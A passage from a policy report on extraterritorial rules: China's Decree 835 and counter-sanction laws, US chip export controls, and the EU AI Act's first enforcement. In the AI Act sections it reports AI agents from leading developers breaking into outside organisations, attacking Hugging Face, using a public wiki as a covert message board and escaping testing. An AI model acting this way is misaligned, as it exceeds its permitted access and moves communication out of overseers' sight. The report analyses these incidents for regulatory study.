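The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 targets people instead of foreign laws. The government can list anyone who directly or indirectly helped to make or carry out discriminatory measures against China, and can also punish their spouses and immediate families (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法*, 2021). The law also lets Chinese companies sue to recover losses. In 2024, one company sued in a Nanjing maritime court and settled for 99.7 million yuan (about $14 million), according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The law firm also counts 67 additions to the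 Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three the year before.

A separate law, the Data Security Law, has been in force since September 2021. Its Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without government approval. For serious violations, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence. The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners advises clients not to share core technical data with foreign authorities without this approval.

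European judges have given such laws no more weight than American judges gave the French one. In April 2024 the European Commission raided the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails stored in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over would break Chinese law, but the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand.

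### Decree 835 step by step

On 13 April 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, published Decree 835, which is dated 7 April. According to Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), the decree's stated purpose is to protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests.

The Ministry of Justice first decides, together with other departments, whether a foreign measure is improper. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, the ministry considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of Chinese citizens and companies, along with any other factor it finds relevant. Unlike the 2021 blocking rules, the decree does not require the measure to restrict trade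 with a third country. Fangda Partners adds that the measure need not discriminate against China, so a law that treats every country's companies alike can still be found improper.

Once the ministry announces its finding, no organisation or individual may carry out the measure or help carry it out. Officials can inspect the premises of anyone they suspect and copy documents. Chinese companies and citizens can ask the ministry for permission to comply, but CMS knew of no public example as of late August. The ministry can also notify companies privately instead of making an announcement, which would make it hard for outsiders to count how often the decree is used.

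The ban has no stated territorial limit. Morgan Lewis reads another clause as claiming jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China. On that reading, China's law against extraterritorial rules would itself apply outside China. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), it is unclear what the ban would require of foreigners outside China.

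The Chinese government can put foreigners who promote or help carry out an improper measure on a Malicious Entity List. It can then bar them from China, freeze their assets there, fine them, and forbid Chinese companies to trade or share data with them. These penalties can extend to any organisation that a listed party controls or helps run. Morgan Lewis warns that "promote" might cover lobbying. The term might also cover a European laboratory that tests Chinese AI models for the Commission.

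The decree also lets the ministry issue prohibition orders, which forbid a particular organisation or person to help carry out a particular measure. Officials can first call a company in for an interview and tell it to correct its conduct. A company that violates an order can lose access to public contracts, foreign trade and cross-border data transfers, and its staff may be unable to leave China. Violating an order under the 2021 rules brings only a warning, an instruction to correct the conduct or a fine.

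Finally, injured Chinese companies can sue anyone who helped carry out the measure, to stop the conduct and recover their losses. The decree creates no new crimes, but the German law firm Gleiss Lutz thinks prosecutors could bring charges for existing offences such as espionage and disclosing state secrets. The European Chamber of Commerce in China complained of the decree's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", the South China Morning Post reported.

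### The first blocking order

The Ministry of Commerce issued its first order under the 2021 rules on 2 May 2026, to protect five private oil refiners that the United States had sanctioned since March 2025 for allegedly buying Iranian oil. The US sanctions froze the refiners' assets and banned transactions with them. The order prohibited recognising, enforcing or complying with the sanctions. It did not specify who had to obey it, as Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* points out, but Debevoise reads it as covering Chinese citizens and companies, foreigners in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies.

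The refiners had relatively little to lose in America, but their banks had much more, because China's big state banks need access to the dollar system. The parent of the largest refiner, Hengli, expected to arrange 235 billion yuan ($34.4 billion) of bank credit in 2026. The US Treasury had written to two Chinese banks to warn that they too could face sanctions.

A few days before the order, China's financial regulator had told the largest of those banks to pause new loans to the five refiners and review their dealings with them, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The regulator also told them not to call in existing loans, and it gave this advice orally before the 1 May holiday, according to The Edge Singapore's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. Because the advice came before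 the order, banks that followed it then were not defying the order. But the advice suggests that Beijing wanted to protect its banks from American sanctions even as it prepared to forbid compliance with them. The regulator and the banks did not comment, and it remains unclear whether lending resumed.

Hengli kept buying Iranian oil, and in August The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil* cited analysts who considered it the main importer. This is weak evidence that the order worked, because private Chinese refiners had bought Iranian oil for years without such an order. The order may have been more useful in negotiations. President Trump visited Beijing less than two weeks after it was issued and afterwards said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refiners, according to press reports cited in Morrison Foerster's *Developments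 of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

Foreign banks face a different danger, because their Chinese subsidiaries can be sued when the parent companies obey American law. In July 2023 the Chinese energy company Haiyue sent about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two American banks, which never completed the transfers. The United States later sanctioned the trader, and the banks told Haiyue that the money was frozen or had gone to the US Treasury. In early 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the full amount plus interest.

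### Two European investigations

The Justice Ministry first used Decree 835 on 15 May 2026, about a month after its publication, against a European Commission investigation of Nuctech. The investigation was under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission act when money from a foreign government distorts competition in Europe. The Commission had reportedly asked Chinese banks for extensive information. The ministry declared these inquiries improper and forbade anyone to assist them.

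On 19 August it made a similar finding about the Commission's review of a planned takeover of Ceconomy, the German owner of the MediaMarkt electronics shops, by the Chinese online retailer JD.com. A ministry spokesperson said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the EU persisted, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026). The announcement objected to demands for "extensive and unnecessary" information from China, without specifying which ones. CMS notes that it did not dispute the EU's right to review the takeover.

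The EU persisted. On 3 November the Commission found that JD.com had received cheap finance, tax incentives and grants from China, and approved the takeover with ten-year conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk*, 2026). JD.com must deal with Ceconomy on market terms and offer its logistics services to competing retailers on the same terms. The Chinese experts quoted in Liu's *EU's approval of JD.com-Ceconomy acquisition shows dialogue works* (2026) saw the approval as a success for negotiation.

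The ban did not stop the Commission from reaching a decision, though it may have reduced the evidence available. JD.com needed the Commission's approval to complete its purchase, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate as far as Chinese law allowed. The regulation also lets the Commission decide on the facts it has when a company withholds information. The Nuctech case will be a harder test because the company is not asking the Commission to approve anything.

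### How American chip controls reach goods made abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The foreign direct product rule covers even a chip that a Chinese company designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes, which ordinary export controls would not cover because it never passes through America.

The rule applies to a chip only if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly all advanced chips meet this condition, because almost every advanced chip factory uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The chip must also exceed set performance levels and be going to China or certain other countries, or to a company with headquarters there.

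The main measure of performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 or more brings the chip under the strictest controls:

Nvidia H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia H20 = 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay below the US export limit, which is a form of geofencing. In April 2025, the United States extended its licence requirement to the H20.

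TSMC stopped taking orders from the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020, when the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. European manufacturers had defied the American pipeline embargo of 1982, which had a similar reach, but TSMC cannot run its factories without American machines, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. The rule works even though China opposes it, because the companies that have to comply are mostly outside China.

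### The worldwide rule and the Ascend guidance

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, China and other adversaries remained shut out, and about 120 countries in between faced national limits. Each could normally import chips with a combined score of 790 million over three years:

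790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100 chips

The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

No government had retaliated. The European Commission had objected to limits on some of its member states, and Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, but the new administration also wanted to sell more American chips abroad, and Trump was in Saudi Arabia promoting such sales that day. The administration therefore dropped the rule mainly for domestic reasons, although the outcome alone might look like a victory for the countries that resisted.

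On the same day, the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The department said Huawei had probably made three Ascend models with American technology and without the required licence. American export rules forbid anyone to buy, use or service a product knowing that somebody broke the rules to make it, so a Chinese company using these chips in China could violate American law. The department's announcement originally said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation, but officials soon changed this to a warning about the risk of a violation.

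China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 21 May by warning that any organisation or individual who carried out the American measures, or helped to, could be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A Chinese company with no business in America could keep using Ascend chips, but a multinational with data centres in both countries risked American penalties if it used them and Chinese penalties if it rejected them on American orders. As in the Bank Melli case, though, a court would struggle to tell whether a company had rejected the chips to obey those orders or for commercial reasons.

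The guidance also influenced other governments. On 19 May a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement the next day without explanation.

The 2021 blocking rules were a poor fit for this dispute because they cover Chinese companies' trade with third countries, and the guidance restricted what those companies did at home. Decree 835 has no such limit, so the Justice Ministry could now declare similar guidance improper and order companies in China to ignore it. The ministry could not make TSMC manufacture chips for Huawei, since TSMC would lose far more by breaking with the United States than by refusing.

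### Retaliation with rare earths

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electric motors and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it answered Trump's new tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Shortages soon reached American factories, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May.

In July the United States allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of an agreement over magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, so the rare earth controls were probably not the only cause. Chinese officials then questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it, which suggests Beijing did not simply want more American chips.

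The clearest exchange began on 29 September, when the United States extended its export restrictions on listed foreign companies to any business in which they owned at least half. Ten days later China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The rule also covered rare earth products made abroad with Chinese technology. Officials would review applications involving advanced chips case by case.

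Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend their new rules for a year. The American concession came within three weeks of China's announcement and suspended a rule that China had specifically attacked. The concession also had little support among American politicians who wanted tighter controls. This is strong evidence that the retaliation worked, but only against the newest American rule. The main American chip controls and China's April licences remained in place. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, but Nvidia wanted this too.

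The Netherlands gave way in a related dispute. On 30 September 2025 its economy minister took powers over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips owned by China's Wingtech, because he feared it would move production capacity abroad. China then banned exports of finished parts from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which threatened European car production. The minister suspended his order in November, citing progress in talks with Beijing. But a Dutch court had separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of the company. As in the data cases, retaliation influenced a government but did not end the court proceedings. Wingtech has since used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to sue Nexperia and its executives in China for about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

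China has responded less forcefully to some AI measures. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's Ministry of Commerce protested, promised "all necessary measures" and asked the United States to use the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The procurement ban governs the US government's own purchases and is not extraterritorial, so Decree 835 would be of little use against it.

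### Denying technology and requiring safety

The chip controls are the closest AI precedent for the EU AI Act, but they have a different purpose. The United States wants to keep banned chips from Chinese companies, which can't gain access by changing their conduct, whereas a developer that meets the AI Act's duties can sell its model in Europe. China therefore has much more reason to fight the chip controls, and its restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 don't show that it would go as far over a safety test.

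The two kinds of rule also depend on different sources of leverage. The United States controls machines and software that foreign chipmakers need, so it can influence them even if they sell nothing in America. The EU has to rely mainly on access to its customers. China can reduce American leverage over time by making its own chips and equipment, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so. A Chinese developer can escape most of the EU's leverage immediately by leaving the EU market.

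China may not recognise the distinction. If the Commission withdrew a Chinese model from the European market on safety grounds, Beijing might well see this as protectionism, as it did in the subsidy cases. But China also requires developers to pass security assessments before offering many AI services to its own public, so it would find it easier to attack how the EU enforced a safety duty than to argue that governments should not impose one.

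### A European demand to a Chinese AI developer

Decree 835 is broad enough to cover a Commission demand for information under the AI Act. Squire Patton Boggs considers EU subsidy controls and disclosure orders from member states to be within the decree's foreseeable scope. The EU could answer that a developer selling to Europeans has an obvious connection with Europe, but that may not prevent an objection. JD.com had such a connection because it was buying a German retailer, and the Justice Ministry still objected to the Commission's questions.

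The risk depends on which documents the Commission requests and where they are held. Requests for internal documents in China carry the most risk, especially if they cover training data, unreleased models or security weaknesses. Such a request would resemble the demands in the Nuctech and JD.com cases, and the Data Security Law could block it even without a new finding under Decree 835. Requests for documents already in Europe carry less risk. The AI Act requires foreign developers of the most advanced models to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the Commission.

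Access to the model itself would be harder to block. If the developer runs its model on servers in Europe, evaluators can test it there without taking anything out of China. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the Commission can download and test those models without anyone's permission. It would need the developer's help to examine a closed model on Chinese servers, or to learn which dangers the developer found before release and what it did about them. China could therefore prevent the Commission from checking how carefully a developer had worked, even if the Commission could test the finished model thoroughly.

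A narrow request would be less likely to provoke Beijing than a broad one. By late August the ministry had issued two findings, both about demands it called excessive, and had not publicly used the decree's heaviest penalties. The Commission could reduce the risk further by inspecting sensitive files through the developer's European office or accepting summaries, though summaries would make it easier for a developer to hide a problem.

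The developer's own interests may matter more than the decree. Alibaba has a large business in Europe and would have reason to seek Beijing's permission to cooperate. A developer with few European assets could cite the decree and refuse, or leave the European market. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people in Italy could still download the model's published weights and run it on their own computers.

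## The EU AI Act as the first direct test

DeepSeek told an Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more customers to lose in Europe, both replied when the European Commission questioned them in 2026 about agents that had hacked outside organisations. American officials have criticised European AI rules since early 2025, but the EU AI Act's duties on advanced models took effect on schedule.

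### Who has to comply

A developer must follow the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models once it places a model on the EU market, which includes selling access over the internet or publishing the model's weights. For AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models, Article 2 also covers a foreign company that sells nothing in Europe if people there use the system's output. An Indian company that ranks job applicants for a Dutch employer would have to comply even if its software never left India.

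A foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free, open-source models don't need a representative unless their models pose systemic risk.

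This gives the Commission a contact in Europe, but the developer still owes any fine. A company with no European assets could therefore ignore one, as 4chan ignored Ofcom's.

### Duties on the most powerful models

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Researchers usually estimate this number by allowing six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would cross the threshold:

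6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent experts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission lists a model's autonomy and tool use among the possible grounds, which is useful now that the law has to cover agents.

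Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the models, and the computers that hold them, against theft and attack.

### The Commission's powers

These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. To examine a model with dangerous hacking abilities, it depended on the developer's goodwill, as The Decoder pointed out after OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic was less forthcoming about its Mythos model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitations came at short notice.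 A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

The Commission's enforcement powers over AI models under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

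Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes how the Commission's powers build on each other. The Commission can demand documents and information, then access to the model. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and in the worst case to withdraw or recall the model. Before such an order, it normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. It can also fine a developer for a misleading answer or for refusing access.

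By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The companies may have granted this access voluntarily, but the Commission could have demanded it at the time.

Fines may be a small part of the threat. In July, the Commission fined Google about 0.25% of its turnover under the Digital Markets Act. At that rate, a developer with €20 billion in turnover would owe €50 million, though the AI Act would allow a fine of up to €600 million. If the Commission ordered the developer to withdraw a model, the developer would lose that model's European sales for as long as the order lasted.

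### American objections and the Code of Practice

In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He said some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". He criticized the EU's content and privacy laws by name.

That April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties on general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission still published the final version on 10 July, ten weeks late. It is hard to say whether the letter changed anything, because news of it broke only a week before the original deadline, when the drafters were already dealing with complaints from developers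 and campaigners.

Most of the large American developers then signed the code, although their government had opposed it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025, along with Mistral of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany. The list included no Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the Act.

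Signing the code had practical advantages, because the Commission checks signatories mainly against the code and must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta gained little freedom by refusing to sign, because the Act binds it anyway. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to sign or to satisfy the code's three chapters in another way.

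American officials continued to object in 2026, though seldom to safety testing. In February the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", objecting to international bodies and treaties. In July the US trade representative complained about the Digital Markets Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect in late July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are products used for sensitive purposes such as choosing whom to hire, or built into goods that already need safety approval. It left the dates for general-purpose models alone:

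| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Omnibus even expanded the AI Office's role by putting it in charge of many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

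A concession to Washington would more naturally have begun with the general-purpose model rules than with the high-risk duties. Washington had attacked the general-purpose rules in its letter, and they fall mostly on American developers, while the high-risk duties bind a German bank as much as an American software company. The American government certainly wanted changes, though. In November 2025 an EU official told the Financial Times that the Commission had been discussing adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made his demand over steel tariffs five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

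European companies also wanted a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused the next day. By November, France and Germany were calling for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules.

The best explanation for why the Commission delayed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models is that the technical standards were unfinished. Companies can show that a high-risk system complies by following European standards, but the bodies writing them had missed their April 2025 deadline. Developers of general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice. In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, still opposed a delay but stressed that the standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital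 chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later, the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers then turned those into fixed start dates.

The Commission could have written its own specifications when the standards were late, so it did not have to delay. Pressure from European industry and governments probably helped persuade it to choose delay, the easier course. American pressure may have helped too, but the delay can be explained without it.

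### The first requests for information

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, according to an official quoted by Euronext. This was just before the AI Office gained its powers, and officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports this date, reporting on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, gives 29 August, but the requests must have been sent before then.

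*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv, this number refers to questions about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. The Commission asked these developers how they keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

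The date of the first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain. Virkkunen said in August that the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. In mid-September the Commission still had not said whether the two companies were among the recipients, according to Cornelißen. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from both, *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. She added that several Chinese companies had received binding requests too, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

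So the two companies received their first request by 9 October at the latest, and possibly weeks earlier. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, dates the questions about the break-ins to October. But Virkkunen, in remarks from that month quoted by Constantin, listed the same topics as the August requests. The companies may therefore have answered general questions first and questions about the break-ins later.

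Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, includes another report, from November, that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions overlap with the ones Bloomberg dates to October, so the November report may describe the same request or a follow-up.

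On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but it would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires prompt reporting, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September, Cornelißen writes, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said recalls were possible in extreme cases.

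The European Commission called a special meeting of its expert panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the experts warned that leading laboratories were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. The AI Office has set up a channel for whistleblowers, which could help it learn of incidents that developers do not report.

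By 4 December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not accused either company of breaking the Act.

### The dispute over the research exemption

Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for such work before release. Zhang argues that together these provisions leave a gap, because a developer can lose control of a model it has never sold. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, agrees that the Act does not cover testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

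An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, so the EU would have a reasonable claim to jurisdiction under international law. The Act may still not cover such an incident, because a developer's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and a model can escape without being sold. The Act's testing exemption does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent breaking out of a test.

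The Commission has a better argument based on the models that both companies already sell in Europe. Article 55 requires a developer to assess systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and versions the developer later builds from that run count as the same model. If an escaped model was an early version of one now on sale, the Commission could ask whether the developer had managed the risks of developing it. Bloomberg's sources hinted at such a case when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

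This argument would not work for a model the developer never sells. Zhang writes that OpenAI had no plans to release the models that got out. The guidelines also do not bind the EU's courts, just as the Commission's guidance on the blocking statute did not bind them in the Bank Melli case.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, which makes the company's position slightly harder to defend. However, a company may report an incident out of caution without conceding that it had to. If OpenAI or Anthropic challenged a fine and won on the exemption, the ruling could remove internal testing from the Act's reach for every developer, which no American threat has come close to achieving.

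### Washington's silence

By early December there was no public sign that the US government had objected to the Commission's requests. When the Commission fined Google in July, the US trade representative complained the same day.

The administration would find these requests harder to attack, because American officials were asking similar questions. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and on 14 October it demanded documents about safety incidents from both developers, according to reports collected by Bot Mutiny. Virkkunen spoke in Dublin about her own requests the same day. The United States had also restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which Cornelißen cites as a reminder of how quickly European software developers can lose access to a model. The European Commission had written to Chinese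 companies too, so Washington could not easily claim that it was singling out American ones.

According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one more likely. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss the idea, but that it would take time.

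None of this shows that the Trump administration accepts the Act. Trump's threats over platform rules often followed fines, but the Commission has not yet fined an AI developer or ordered one to withdraw a model. Answering a request for information takes a company little more than lawyers' time, so the administration has lost nothing by waiting.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Like Korean antitrust law, it explicitly bases jurisdiction on domestic effects, whereas the EU's duties on model developers depend on a sale.

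A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. Small foreign developers are therefore exempt. The EU Act's version of this duty applies regardless of a developer's size.

The Korean safety duties apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold, and that meet other criteria. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. When the law took effect, the ministry said no existing model qualified.

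The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. Even after that, the fine would be too small to matter much to a large developer. It would have better reasons to comply, such as protecting its reputation and selling to Korean companies and public bodies.

The United States was pressing South Korea over digital rules at the time. In a joint trade statement in November 2025, Seoul promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. The statement named platform regulation and the fees that Korean network operators want from streaming services. It did not mention the AI law, which took effect as planned two months later.

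The promise may have encouraged the government to be lenient with American developers, but the grace period has a simpler domestic explanation. In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups shortly before the law took effect, 98% said they had no system for complying with it. The government had also presented the law largely as a way to promote the Korean AI industry, and early fines would have fallen on the companies it wanted to help.

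## What the cases have in common and what they predict for AI

South Korea was under American pressure to regulate AI developers lightly, but it also wanted to protect its own start-ups. Most of the eight disputes involved a similar mix of foreign and domestic motives.

### The eight disputes side by side

The main resisting states are in brackets.

| Rule | Text | Timing | Enforcement | Companies |
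|---|---|---|---|---|
| American antitrust and sanctions law (Britain, France, EU) | Survived | Cuba lawsuits suspended from 1996 to 2019 | Pipeline embargo lifted after five months, Iran sanctions enforced | Defied the embargo but left Iran |
| EU carbon charge on long-haul flights (China, India, US) | Survived, with repeated exemptions | Suspended since 2012 | None | Twelve airlines refused to report, others bought allowances |
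| EU limits on data transfers (US) | Survived, and American surveillance rules changed | No lasting delay | Court annulled two approvals, regulator fined Meta | Mostly kept transferring data |
| Digital services taxes (US) | Repealed in Canada and India, kept in Britain and France | France paused collection in 2020 | Britain and France still collect | Paid |
| EU platform rules (US) | Survived | Google decision 16 months late | Fines continued, far below the maximum | Mostly complied |
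| British online safety law (US) | Survived | No known delay | Companies paid two of eleven fines | Large ones mostly complied, some small ones refused |
| American chip controls (China) | Main rules survived | Newest rule suspended for a year in 2025 | Main rules enforced | Chipmakers outside China obeyed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (US) | Survived | On schedule | Requests for information, no fines yet | Most large American developers signed the code |

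Resisting states rarely got a rule repealed, and only Canada and India abolished the disputed measure. Postponing enforcement is usually easier than repealing a law, and in five disputes the regulating state suspended or delayed at least part of its rule, although Google's long wait may have had other causes.

### What explains the results

A rule that falls mainly on one country's companies gives that country a reason to complain, but that doesn't predict whether the rule will survive. Digital taxes and platform rules both fall mostly on American companies, yet Canada repealed its tax while the EU kept its platform law. The carbon charge applied to European and foreign airlines on the same terms, but resistance still stopped it almost completely on long-haul flights.

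The amount of money at stake is a poor guide too. The carbon charge would have cost about 50 cents a passenger at first. Britain and France had more reason to keep their digital taxes because their budgets had come to rely on the revenue. The AI Act brings in no regular revenue, so finance ministers have no such reason to defend it.

Dependence on the resisting state's market fits Canada's case well, but it can't explain why India gave way and Britain did not. Larger samples give it more support. *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions* (Elliott and Richardson, 1997) covers 87 disputes in which the United States used or considered using Section 301. A country whose exports to the United States were higher by 6.9% of its national income was about 13 percentage points more likely to give way.

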